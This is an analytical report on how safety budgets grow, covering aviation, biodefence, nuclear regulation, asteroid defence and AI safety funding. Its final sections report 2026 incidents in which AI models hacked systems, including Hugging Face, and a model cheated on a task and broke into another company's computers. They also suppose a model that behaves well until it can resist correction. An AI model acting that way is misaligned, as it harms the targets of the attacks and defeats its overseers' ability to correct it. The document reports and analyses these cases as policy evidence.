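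On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. They were in airspace that had no radar coverage and where controllers didn't have to keep aircraft apart. Congress provided more money for radar and controllers. In the spring of 1958, two more collisions, both between airliners and military jets, killed about 60 people, and Congress then passed the Federal Aviation Act. The act created what is now the FAA and made it responsible for both safety rules and air traffic control. Collisions were the immediate problem, so a large part of the new money went to air traffic control, which is still the largest part of the FAA's budget.

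Accident investigation became separate from regulation in stages. The NTSB began in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, alongside the FAA. A 1974 law made it fully independent, so it could criticise the department without answering to it.

### Spending, flights and accidents

American airlines have become much safer since the 1990s, but the improvement doesn't correspond closely to changes in the Aviation Safety office's budget. The figures below are rounded and exclude small commuter and charter operators, as well as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

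| Decade | Flights a year | Fatal accidents per million flights | Aviation Safety office around the end of the decade, in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | About 9m | About 0.4 | About $1.3bn |
| 2000s | About 11m | About 0.2 | About $1.9bn |
| 2010s | About 9.5m | About 0.06 | About $1.8bn |

These airlines had more than 30 fatal accidents in the 1990s and about six in the 2010s, a drop too large to be luck. Nuclear power has had too few serious accidents to compare decades in this way.

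The cause of the fall in accidents is much harder to establish. The office's budget grew by almost half in the 2000s and the accident rate fell by about half, so spending may have improved safety. But in the 2010s the budget hardly changed in real terms, and the rate fell by another two thirds. Earlier spending may have had a delayed effect. The improvement may also have come mostly from better engines, flight simulators, collision warnings and airlines' own efforts to avoid a disaster.

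Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight, worldwide, fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Flying became safer under regulators with very different budgets, which suggests that American public spending wasn't the only cause. But many of those countries copy the FAA's rules and fly aircraft that it approved, so they benefit from its budget too, which makes the effect of American spending hard to separate from that of their own.

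There is better evidence for particular rules than for the budget as a whole. In the 1970s, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and American airlines had far fewer such crashes afterwards. People had to be paid to write and enforce the rule, but we can't tell from its benefit what another $100 million for the office would achieve.

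A low accident rate can also hide a serious weakness. Between February 2009 and January 2025, accidents killed only two passengers on these airlines. Then an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The FAA now acknowledges deficiencies in how it oversees air traffic control, which it also runs. It has requested $7.4 million and 63 positions to improve that oversight. An international audit had also listed 14 areas where the agency wasn't meeting standards.

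### How manufacturers do the FAA's work

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises people outside the agency to make some safety findings on its behalf, a practice called delegation. Some are individual specialists, but large manufacturers have units of employees who review test results and certify that parts of a design meet the rules. The manufacturer pays these employees, and the FAA supervises the unit and can keep any decision for itself.

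Around the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. As an illustration, if each employee spent half their time on this work and cost Boeing $250,000 a year, the company was paying about $188 million a year. That is half the current budget of the FAA's entire certification service, and Boeing is one of dozens of companies whose employees do this work.

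Delegation has advantages because a manufacturer's engineers know their aircraft better than any outsider could, and the government would struggle to hire enough people with the same skills. The FAA had also delegated much of its certification work throughout the decades when flying became much safer. But delegation depends on the manufacturer's employees feeling free to report problems and on the FAA knowing which decisions to make itself.

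### The 737 MAX

Neither condition held for the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on only one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

Boeing originally designed MCAS to make small adjustments in rare conditions at high speed. During development, the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail's control surface about four times as far. Key FAA staff didn't know the full extent of the change. The agency agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction within seconds.

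In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air plane until it crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

The FAA's delegation of certification work to Boeing contributed to these failures. Early in the project, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. In a survey that year, 39% of the Boeing employees who did certification work reported undue pressure. An international panel of regulators later found that the FAA hadn't known enough about how MCAS worked and might have had too few engineers overseeing Boeing.

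The agency also made a serious mistake unrelated to delegation. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to a malfunction but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after that analysis.

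In 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gave the FAA a say in which employees serve in the manufacturers' certification units, and banned companies from interfering with those employees' work. Problems at Boeing continued, and in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. The FAA had relied heavily on Boeing's paperwork to monitor the company's factories. After the blowout, it sent in more inspectors.

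More public oversight would cost little compared with such failures. For FY2027, the FAA has requested $5.3 million for 45 more staff to oversee manufacturers and aircraft operators, and it plans to put more inspectors on factory floors. The new staff would work about half the year on average, so each would cost roughly $230,000 for a full year. At that rate, doubling the 45-person office that oversaw Boeing would have cost about $10 million a year. The 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Another 45 people might have noticed the change to MCAS, but only if Boeing had shared the details or the FAA had kept the system under its own review. They would have made less difference after the first crash, because the FAA already had the warning it needed.

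## What does biosecurity cost the public?

The US government spent about $12 billion, or roughly $36 per resident, on defence against biological threats in fiscal year 2022, by its own broadest count. That is more than five times what the country spends on aviation safety and about twelve times the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget. The total is less than $1 billion if it includes only programmes whose sole purpose is to protect civilians from deliberate attacks.

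The larger figure is high partly because the government is often the only customer. Airlines buy their own collision warning systems, but hardly anyone except a government will buy an anthrax vaccine, so taxpayers pay to develop, make and store it, and to replace it when it expires.

### What the terms cover

Biosecurity, in its narrow sense, means keeping dangerous organisms and the means of making them away from people who would misuse them. Biodefence means preparing for a biological attack, for example by stockpiling vaccines or watching for unusual infections. Pandemic preparedness covers large outbreaks of any origin, though most are natural. People use all three terms loosely. *Human security as biosecurity* calls biosecurity "a nebulous term" and cites a definition that also includes laboratory accidents and invasive species.

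The total for the United States depends heavily on which programmes are counted.

| What the count includes | Fiscal year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes solely for civilian biodefence | 2014 (request) | $0.8bn |
| Programmes against biological attacks and accidents | 2017 | About $1.7bn |
| The above, pandemic influenza and emerging diseases | 2017 | About $3.0bn |
| All civilian biodefence, including programmes with other aims | 2014 (request) | $6.7bn |
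| All biodefence and pandemic preparedness, civilian and military | 2022 | $12.1bn |
| All health security, including nuclear and chemical threats | 2017 | $12.9bn |

Both figures for 2014 come from *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013), which found that 88% of the money was for programmes that also served other purposes. For example, grants that help hospitals cope with a sudden rush of patients are useful after an earthquake as well as an anthrax attack.

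*Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) attributed about 13% of 2017 health security funding to bioterrorism, 10% to pandemic influenza and emerging diseases, and more than half to general preparedness. It also pointed out that nobody in the federal government was adding up the funding for these programmes.

Congress later required an official count of biodefence spending. The Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) counts $12.1 billion across 16 departments and agencies, including $8.2 billion for the health department. It excludes emergency COVID-19 money and classified spending. Agencies estimated the biodefence share of programmes that only partly concerned biodefence, so the total is approximate.

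Very little of the money is for biosecurity in the narrow sense. In the FY2023 request, about 3% of the funding that the Office of Management and Budget could categorize was for prevention, and most was for preparedness.

### Before and after the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two senators. The spores infected 22 people and killed five. American spending on civilian biodefence then rose about eighteenfold in four years.

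The longest record of public biosecurity spending is a series of yearly articles in the journal *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*, now called *Health Security*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) gives a wider count that includes military programmes and the Postal Service.

| Fiscal year | Civilian biodefence | Wider count |
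|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $0.4bn | $1.3bn |
| 2005 | $7.6bn | $9.5bn |
| 2007 | $5.5bn | $6.2bn |
| 2009 | $8.2bn | – |
| 2012 | $5.6bn | – |
| 2014 (request) | $6.7bn | – |

FY2001 is a fair baseline because it ended on 30 September 2001, before anyone had died from the anthrax letters. The health department's biosecurity funding grew fastest, from $324 million in FY2001 to $3.0 billion in FY2002 and $4.0 billion in FY2003.

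The peaks in 2005 and 2009 overstate what agencies spent in those years. They include large sums that Congress put into Project BioShield, a fund for buying medicines and vaccines, which agencies spent over several years. Excluding BioShield, civilian spending stayed between $5.4 billion and $6.1 billion from FY2006 to FY2013, while inflation reduced the dollar's value by about 13%.

Later articles in the series cover the wider subject of health security, so spending appears to double. *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, reports a total of $14.2 billion for FY2018 on that basis. Combining the older and newer figures into one series would show a second surge that mostly didn't happen.

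### Project BioShield

Companies have little reason to develop a treatment for smallpox or anthrax, since they may never sell a dose. Congress created Project BioShield in 2004 to guarantee them a buyer. Congress set aside $5.593 billion for the program for fiscal years 2004 to 2013, an average of $559 million a year.

By FY2011, Congress had removed $1.461 billion from the fund, more than a quarter of its money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*. Some of it went to pandemic influenza and basic research. Setting money aside for ten years gave companies more confidence than yearly budgets would have, but later Congresses could still remove it.

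BioShield's first large contract failed. In 2004, the government agreed to pay VaxGen, a small company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen fell behind, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006. Because BioShield mainly paid on delivery, the government kept most of the money but lost time. The failure showed that a promise to buy the finished product didn't help a small company pay for the years of trials and factory work that had to come first.

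Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) that year to pay for this middle stage. BARDA is now part of the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the health department's emergency agency, which also runs BioShield and the national stockpile of medical supplies. The figures below are from ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*.

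| Budget line | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | $1,015m | $1,050m | $654m |
| Project BioShield | $825m | $850m | $725m |
| Pandemic influenza | $308m | $308m | $308m |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $980m | $1,000m | $938m |
| ASPR, whole agency | $3,628m | About $3,693m | $3,337m |

Adjusted for inflation, BioShield's $850 million about equals its original yearly average. BARDA's proposed cut is smaller than it looks because about $105 million of it would move to a new budget line for salaries and running costs. Congress hasn't settled the FY2027 figures.

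The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is responsible for earlier-stage research and had $2.9 billion for work on medical countermeasures in FY2025. Its infectious disease institute, NIAID, does most of its work on infection. The American Society for Microbiology's *Federal Science and Public Health Funding Page* reports that the administration wants to cut NIAID's budget from $6.5 billion to $4.75 billion, though that budget also covers subjects such as HIV and allergies.

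### What the surge bought

The clearest results of biosecurity spending are the products it has funded. BioShield had added 11 new products to the national stockpile by the time *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* was published, but the paper describes the programme's success as a matter of "considerable debate". By March 2026, BARDA's support had led to 110 approvals, licences and clearances by the Food and Drug Administration. That number is a weak measure of protection because a diagnostic test counts as much as a vaccine, and some of the products may never be needed.

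At least one product developed with BARDA and BioShield money, a smallpox vaccine, has already been useful. In 2022, health workers gave more than a million doses of it to people at risk of mpox, a related disease. Supplies were short when the outbreak began because the government had let about 20 million doses expire in earlier years. Maintaining a stockpile therefore requires continued spending to replace doses as they expire.

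The money also improved laboratories and research. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, describes a "brief surge" in which many of roughly 2,000 American laboratories bought equipment and hired staff. *Emerging Infectious Diseases* reports that NIAID paid for at least 60 major projects in FY2002–2004, as well as eight regional research centres and 11 high-security laboratories.

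Some of those buildings were not in full use until long after the emergency that had justified them. NIAID chose Boston University for one of the two largest laboratories in 2003, but lawsuits and safety reviews delayed work there on the most dangerous pathogens until 2018.

It is less clear that BioWatch is worth its cost. It collects air samples in more than 30 American cities to detect an attack before people fall ill, and it cost $747 million from FY2007 to FY2014, including the amount requested for FY2014. In roughly its first decade, it produced more than a hundred positive results, all apparently from naturally occurring organisms. This doesn't prove that BioWatch is useless, since there may have been no attack to detect, but repeated false alarms can make officials slow to act on a real one.

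It is unknown whether the whole programme made Americans much safer. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* found no quantitative assessment of how much US health security spending had reduced the chance of bioterrorism or natural pandemics. GAO's *Biodefense* (2019) still listed long-standing weaknesses in how the country detected and responded to biological events, nearly 18 years after the anthrax letters.

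### Was the money misdirected?

Many microbiologists thought so. In early 2005, 758 of them signed an open letter to the director of NIH, complaining that biodefence was drawing money and scientists away from research that mattered more to public health. They compared grants from NIAID in 1996–2000 with those since 2001:

| Subject of grant | 1996–2000 | Since 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens on the list of likely bioweapons | 33 | 497 |
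| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 |
| Harmless microbes used as models | 490 | 289 |

The last two rows show falls of 27% and 41%, but the later period was probably only about four years long, while the earlier one was five, so the annual averages fell by closer to 9% and 26%. The growth in bioweapons research is far too large for the difference in length to explain.

Miller's *Biodefense spending by the numbers* reported that NIAID disputed the letter. Officials argued that Congress had provided the biodefence money on top of NIAID's other funds, so most of it wouldn't otherwise have gone to ordinary microbiology. They also expected research on anthrax or plague to help with natural infections. Both arguments have some merit, but a new grant can still attract a scientist who would have studied tuberculosis, even if nobody cuts the tuberculosis budget.

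The misdirection was more serious if an attack was unlikely, and the critics and the government disagreed about how likely one was. Anyone who expected a mass attack within a few years could accept slower progress on common infections, but people who thought the government was overreacting to five deaths would consider that a bad trade.

The more serious criticism is that the surge created new dangers. In 2008, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, had sent the letters. Ivins died before prosecutors could bring charges, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores had come from. If the FBI was right, the attack that led to the surge came from inside the biodefence programme, and the government responded by giving many more people access to dangerous organisms.

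Accidents are a risk too. In 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax. A year later, the Defense Department discovered that an Army site in Utah had been sending out live anthrax spores for years in samples that were supposed to contain only dead ones.

Supporters of the laboratories reply that scientists can't develop treatments without handling the organisms, and that modern containment is safer than crowding the work into older buildings. After 2001, Congress tightened the rules, requiring laboratories to register and their staff to pass security checks. These measures lower the risk per worker, but the total risk can still grow if the number of workers rises faster than the risk per worker falls. Counting the laboratories and deciding how many the country needed would have been sensible before paying for more,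 but GAO found in 2009 that no single agency was responsible for doing so.

### Estimates of what is needed

Biosecurity has several official or semi-official estimates of how much money it needs, which AI safety largely lacks. These estimates range from about $2 billion to $31 billion a year, mainly because they cover different work. The COVID-19 pandemic also made people willing to consider much larger sums.

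| Estimate | Yearly amount | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank, before COVID-19 | $1.9–3.4bn | Minimum standards for human and animal health systems worldwide |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2021 | $10bn | American technology programme |
| G20 panel, 2021 | $15bn | Extra international finance |
| White House plan, 2021 | $6.5–9.3bn | American pandemic preparedness |
| World Bank and World Health Organization, 2022 | $31.1bn | Preparedness worldwide, from all sources |
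| ASPR, 2026 | $13.4bn | American medical countermeasures |

In January 2021, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former American politicians and officials, proposed spending $10 billion a year for ten years on an effort modelled on the Apollo programme. It listed 15 technologies to develop, such as vaccines for each major family of viruses and ways to stop infections spreading through buildings. The $10 billion seems to be a judgement about the scale of the effort, not a sum of the costs of the 15 technologies. Congress never funded a programme of that size.

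The G20 panel estimated how much international money it would take to fill gaps in disease surveillance, national health systems, the supply of vaccines and treatments, and global coordination. Its estimate was at least $75 billion over five years, or $15 billion a year, on top of existing aid and what countries should spend at home. The panel wanted $10 billion of this each year to go through a new global fund.

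In 2022, the World Bank and the World Health Organization made a fuller calculation for the G20. They estimated that countries needed $26.4 billion a year for things such as laboratories and trained staff, and that regional and global bodies needed $4.7 billion, for a total of $31.1 billion. After subtracting what governments and donors could be expected to provide, they found a gap of $10.5 billion a year. This gap is the figure to compare with the panel's $15 billion, because the total includes money that countries would spend anyway.

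Donors responded by setting up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank in 2022. They pledged roughly $3 billion in about two years, and the fund awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants. The panel had wanted $10 billion a year. Countries receiving grants add their own money, and the fund isn't the only source of finance, but the shortfall is still large.

The White House plan of September 2021 estimated a cost of $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. It set goals, such as having enough vaccine for the whole American population within about four months of identifying a new threat, and added up the estimated cost of each area of work. Vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests made up $41 billion, or 63% of the total. Officials hoped for at least $15 billion at the start, but Congress didn't pass the bill that would have provided it.

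The administration then raised its request to $88.2 billion over five years in its FY2023 budget, with $81.7 billion for the health department and $6.5 billion for work abroad. Congress didn't approve that either, but it did raise the combined yearly budgets for BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile from about $2.1 billion in FY2021 to $2.9 billion in FY2026, an increase of about 15% after inflation. The government also redirected $5 billion of COVID-19 money to developing better vaccines and treatments for the disease, work that overlapped with the plan's aims.

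The newest American estimate, ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (July 2026), puts the cost of developing, buying and storing medical countermeasures at $66.9 billion for FY2025–2029. If budgets stayed at the level the President requested for FY2026, they would fall $33.5 billion short, half of the total. But Congress gave BARDA, BioShield, pandemic influenza and the stockpile about $675 million more than the request. Continuing at that level would reduce the shortfall to roughly $31.5 billion.

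Agency staff used professional judgement to estimate the figures for FY2027 onwards, "without regard to competing priorities". The total therefore includes everything the agencies think worth doing, without a test of whether the last billion dollars would be well spent. The estimates also assume very rapid growth. Funding for BARDA's programmes would rise from $1.8 billion in FY2026 to $13.7 billion in FY2027, fall to $8.5 billion and then rise again. Even if the country needs all of these products, BARDA might struggle to find enough good projects, trial sites and factories within a year.

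ASPR says its estimate doesn't replace the President's budget request, although CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* describes it as a proposed budget. For FY2027, the President requested less than $1.8 billion for the same BARDA programmes, even including the salaries that would move elsewhere. ASPR's estimate of the need is almost eight times that amount.

### The treaty against biological weapons

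The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or keeping biological weapons. Its permanent staff, the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, has had three or four people for most of its existence. The convention's whole budget, including meetings, is about $2 million a year, while the United States spends roughly $12 billion a year on biodefence.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation with about 500 staff and a budget of around €80 million a year. Much of that pays for inspections, which the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't have. Negotiators spent years on a system for checking compliance with the biological treaty, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose American companies' secrets.

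The unit's budget is small because governments gave it a small job. It mostly organises meetings, collects countries' voluntary declarations and helps them write national laws. Doubling its staff would cost very little and could probably improve that work, but it wouldn't give the unit the power to inspect anyone. An inspection system might not work well even with plenty of money, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon.

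### Where AI and biological risk overlap

The British government said in 2023 that it was spending about £1.5 billion a year on biological security. The UK's new £165 million (about $220 million) biosecurity initiative is a sizeable addition to that, though HM Treasury didn't say how many years the money covers.

The AI Biosecurity Lab, which gets £100 million of it, will be an independent nonprofit with close ties to the government's health, animal health and defence laboratories. According to the Cabinet Office, its first tasks will be to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government also hopes to attract philanthropic money.

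Early detection and quick vaccines could limit the harm of a biological weapon made with AI, but they would work equally well against a natural outbreak. Neither of the lab's first tasks involves making AI models safer. Its £100 million therefore belongs mainly under biosecurity, and anyone comparing AI safety and biosecurity budgets should not count it in both.

The lab may also have more computing than its staff can use. IFP's CAISI budget allows $456,000 a year per person. At that rate, £100 million would pay for about 58 people for five years, or fewer if the lab needs expensive biological equipment. For 58 people, the companies' support of up to £200 million could come to more than $900,000 per person each year, about 30 times what IFP allows for computing. AI agents that search for new drugs could use a great deal of computing, but someone would still have to test the results on cells,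 animals and people.

Relying on donated credits could also cause a conflict of interest. The lab will study biological risks "enabled by advances in AI", and two of the companies making those advances will supply its main tools. The lab may need to warn the government that one of these companies' models is dangerous, which would be easier if it had enough public money to buy computing elsewhere.

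## Do safety budgets grow only after disasters?

Disasters have caused some of the fastest growth in safety budgets, such as the eighteenfold rise in American biodefence spending after the anthrax letters, but some disasters led to almost no new spending. Other safety budgets grew for years without a disaster. NASA spends about 80 times as much on protecting Earth from asteroids as it did in 2009, although no asteroid has killed anyone in that time.

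By early December, after the AI incidents of 2026, the UK had announced £160 million of new money for AISI and a new unit to deal with AI agents, while the US Congress had appropriated nothing extra for CAISI.

### Growth across the fields

| Budget | Starting level | Main trigger | Rise | Years taken | How much lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | $1.49bn (FY1979) | Three Mile Island | 15% | 2 | None by FY1985 |
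| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | $1.13bn (FY2005) | Forecast of new reactors | 31% | 9 | None by FY2026 |
| FAA's Aviation Safety office | About $1.3bn (around 2000) | No single event | Almost half | About 10 | Nearly all |
| US civilian biodefence | $0.4bn (FY2001) | Anthrax letters | About 18-fold | 4 | About 70% by FY2012 |
| US medical countermeasures | About $2.1bn (FY2021) | COVID-19 | About 15% | 5 | All so far |
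| NASA's planetary defence | $3.7m (FY2009) | Space missions | About 80-fold | 15 | All so far, but NASA projects a large fall |

The percentage rises are adjusted for inflation. The two multiples aren't, but inflation accounts for only a small part of them. The Grand Canyon collision is missing because much of the money that followed it went to air traffic control.

Three of the six rises followed a disaster, but the table leaves out disasters that had little effect on budgets. After Fukushima, for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requested an increase of less than 2%.

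The size of a disaster is also a poor guide to the size of the response. The anthrax letters killed five people and COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, yet regular budgets for medical countermeasures rose by only about 15% after inflation in response to COVID-19. The comparison is a little unfair, because Congress also spent very large emergency sums on COVID-19, and the regular budgets were already high from the earlier surge. The anthrax letters also came just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Congress was willing to fund almost any measure that seemed to protect against terrorism.

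### Focusing events

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. The idea comes from John Kingdon, who described policymaking as three separate streams: the problems people notice, the proposals experts have ready, and the political mood. A new policy becomes likely when the three meet, and a disaster can bring them together. The opportunity may not last long, so people who already have a proposal have an advantage.

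*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents it examined changed which issues dominated debate in their field. After an event, interest groups often tried to widen or contain the debate. The effects varied with the kind of event and with who was already active in the field. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a review of this research, also concludes that the effects of such "focusing events" vary over time and between fields.

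The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 had an unusually clear effect. According to Birkland, public anger over the visible damage ended 14 years of deadlock in Congress over oil spill cleanup laws. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less concrete results because its effects were intangible and people were already deeply divided over nuclear power.

This is good evidence that disasters change what politicians talk about, but weaker evidence that disasters change budgets, because a government can respond with an inquiry or a new rule, which may cost very little.

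### Panic and neglect

People in global health often describe its funding as a cycle of "panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest when it ends. In December 2014, Congress provided $5.4 billion in emergency money for Ebola. When Zika spread in 2016, the White House asked for $1.9 billion in February, but Congress didn't act until late September and provided only $1.1 billion. In the meantime, officials moved more than $500 million of unspent Ebola money to Zika.

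The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget followed the same pattern after Three Mile Island, and the whole increase had disappeared in real terms within six years. Biodefence fits less well, because its funding fell from the peak but stayed more than ten times as high as before the anthrax letters. One likely reason is that the money created lasting commitments, such as laboratories to run and stockpiles to replenish, and that companies and universities wanted the programmes to continue.

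### How NASA's asteroid budget grew

Planetary defence means finding asteroids and comets that could hit Earth and, if necessary, deflecting them. No impact in modern times has caused mass deaths, so the planetary defence budget is a useful test of whether a government will pay to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened.

In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left marks as large as Earth. That year, members of Congress called for a survey of objects near Earth at least 1 kilometre wide, and NASA began one in 1998 for about $4 million a year. In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020.

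Congress didn't fund the new target. In *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, Dreier (2019) reports that the search continued for five years on less than $4 million a year, less than NASA headquarters spent on travel. The budget then grew quickly.

| Fiscal year | Budget | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7m | – |
| 2012 | $20.4m | Search for asteroids that astronauts could visit |
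| 2014 | $40.5m | Plan to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
| 2019 | $157m | DART, a test of deflecting an asteroid |
| 2024 | $297m | NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding asteroids |
| 2028 (projected) | $81m | End of most spending on NEO Surveyor |

In February 2013, a meteor 18 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. The budget doubled the next year, but Dreier points out that the White House had already settled its FY2014 request when the meteor arrived. Congress might have cut the request without Chelyabinsk, though it had provided about as much as NASA asked for in the two previous years.

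Dreier, who works for the Planetary Society, a group that promotes space exploration, attributes the early increases to NASA's plans to send astronauts to asteroids. NASA needed to find suitable asteroids, so a bigger search helped this much larger programme. Congress began funding DART before NASA formally proposed the mission, probably because the Maryland laboratory that managed it was finishing another spacecraft and needed work. In September 2022, DART hit an asteroid and changed its orbit.

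By FY2024, 86% of the planetary defence budget went to NEO Surveyor, a telescope whose main purpose is to meet the 2005 target. NASA had proposed delaying the telescope by two years in its FY2023 request, as SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* reports. Congress responded in 2022 with a law telling NASA to give it priority. For FY2026, Congress provided $300 million, more than the $266 million the White House had requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*.

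The search target brought in money only after a long delay and repeated pressure from Congress. Events seem to have influenced the targets more than the budgets. The best explanation for the budget growth until about 2019 is that planetary defence was useful to people with other goals.

Most of the increase has also gone to spacecraft. Excluding NEO Surveyor, the FY2024 budget was about $41 million, almost the same as the whole budget ten years earlier and about a quarter less after inflation. By April 2025, NASA had found only about 45% of the objects it was supposed to find by 2020. NASA's Office of Inspector General found in *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) that one full-time civil servant, helped by one contractor, was overseeing the planetary defence office.

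The growth may not last either. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) projects that funding will fall from $346 million in FY2027 to $81 million in FY2028, when NEO Surveyor is due to launch. Some of that fall is normal, because a telescope costs less to run than to build. But NASA has no later mission planned to find or deflect asteroids, according to its Office of Inspector General.

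### What followed the AI incidents of 2026

Public funding for AI safety research began without a disaster. The UK and US set up their AI safety institutes in 2023, and the UK's institute, AISI, already had £66 million a year before the incidents of 2026.

The attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July was one of a series of hacks by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, according to Johnson's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026). Cyberattacks by people using AI also rose sharply in the autumn.

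American politicians mostly responded with letters, hearings and bills. In September, House members from both parties demanded immediate action (Camden, 2026, *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*). In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds pressed the administration for independent testing and federal safety standards (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact.

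None of this changed CAISI's appropriation. Six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Trump signed a law that funds the government through December (Williams, 2026). In November, ABC News reported that the centre still had $10 million a year.

Several proposals for more money came before the July incident: the administration's $27 million request, Obernolte's bill and the withdrawn $100 million amendment. In June, Babin suggested in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that CAISI might need even more than the proposed amendments would allow. The incident gave Obernolte a stronger argument for a sum he already supported.

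The incident may have done more for cyber defence. Raw Story's *GOP rushes to save election security agency gutted by Trump* (2026) relayed a report that Republicans were moving to restore money and staff to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure. This was a proposal rather than an appropriation, and the agency's main job isn't AI safety research.

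The Senate's draft budget for FY2027 doesn't show a clear response either. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summarises the bill without giving a figure for CAISI. The same bill would raise funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, from $235 million to $414 million. That increase is almost 18 times CAISI's budget, but worries about China's access to American chips could explain it without any AI incident.

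Britain's response involved more money. The job of the new £40 million agentic unit matches the incidents so closely that they probably influenced the decision to create it. Whether they also led to AISI's extra £120 million is less clear. Parliament still has to approve both sums, but it almost always approves such spending, so these announcements are much stronger evidence of future spending than an American budget request is.

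It is too early to conclude that the incidents won't affect American budgets. The administration wrote its FY2027 request before July, so the first full request it can write in response is due in February 2027. But Congress can act faster, as it did in the first year after the anthrax letters.

The argument over what caused the incidents could affect how much public money follows. At a House hearing on 2 December, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation called for mandatory tests before release and reports of serious incidents to federal regulators. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argued that the incidents "trace back to human decisions" and that existing law could hold companies responsible. Plummer's approach would need many more government testers, while Chilson's might need little new research money because it would rely more on courts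 and existing agencies.

### When the first disaster might be very large

Waiting for a disaster before raising safety budgets is less reckless when small accidents usually come before large ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance is 20% for an alarming but limited AI accident and 1% for a catastrophe. The limited accident would come first about 95% of the time. If each had a 1% chance, the catastrophe would come first half the time.

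The incidents of 2026 show that AI can cause limited accidents, but these may give no warning of the worst ones. It is fairly easy to notice when a model cheats on a task and breaks into another company's computers, but a model that behaves well until it is capable enough to resist correction might cause no small accidents of that kind.

Even a clear warning is useful only if governments respond in time. Congress set its asteroid target in 2005. If NEO Surveyor launches in 2028 and needs 10 to 12 years, NASA will have taken 33 to 35 years to meet it. Objects at least 140 metres wide hit Earth about once every 20,000 years, so the chance of an impact in that time is only about 1 in 600. For a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance over the same period would be about 29%.

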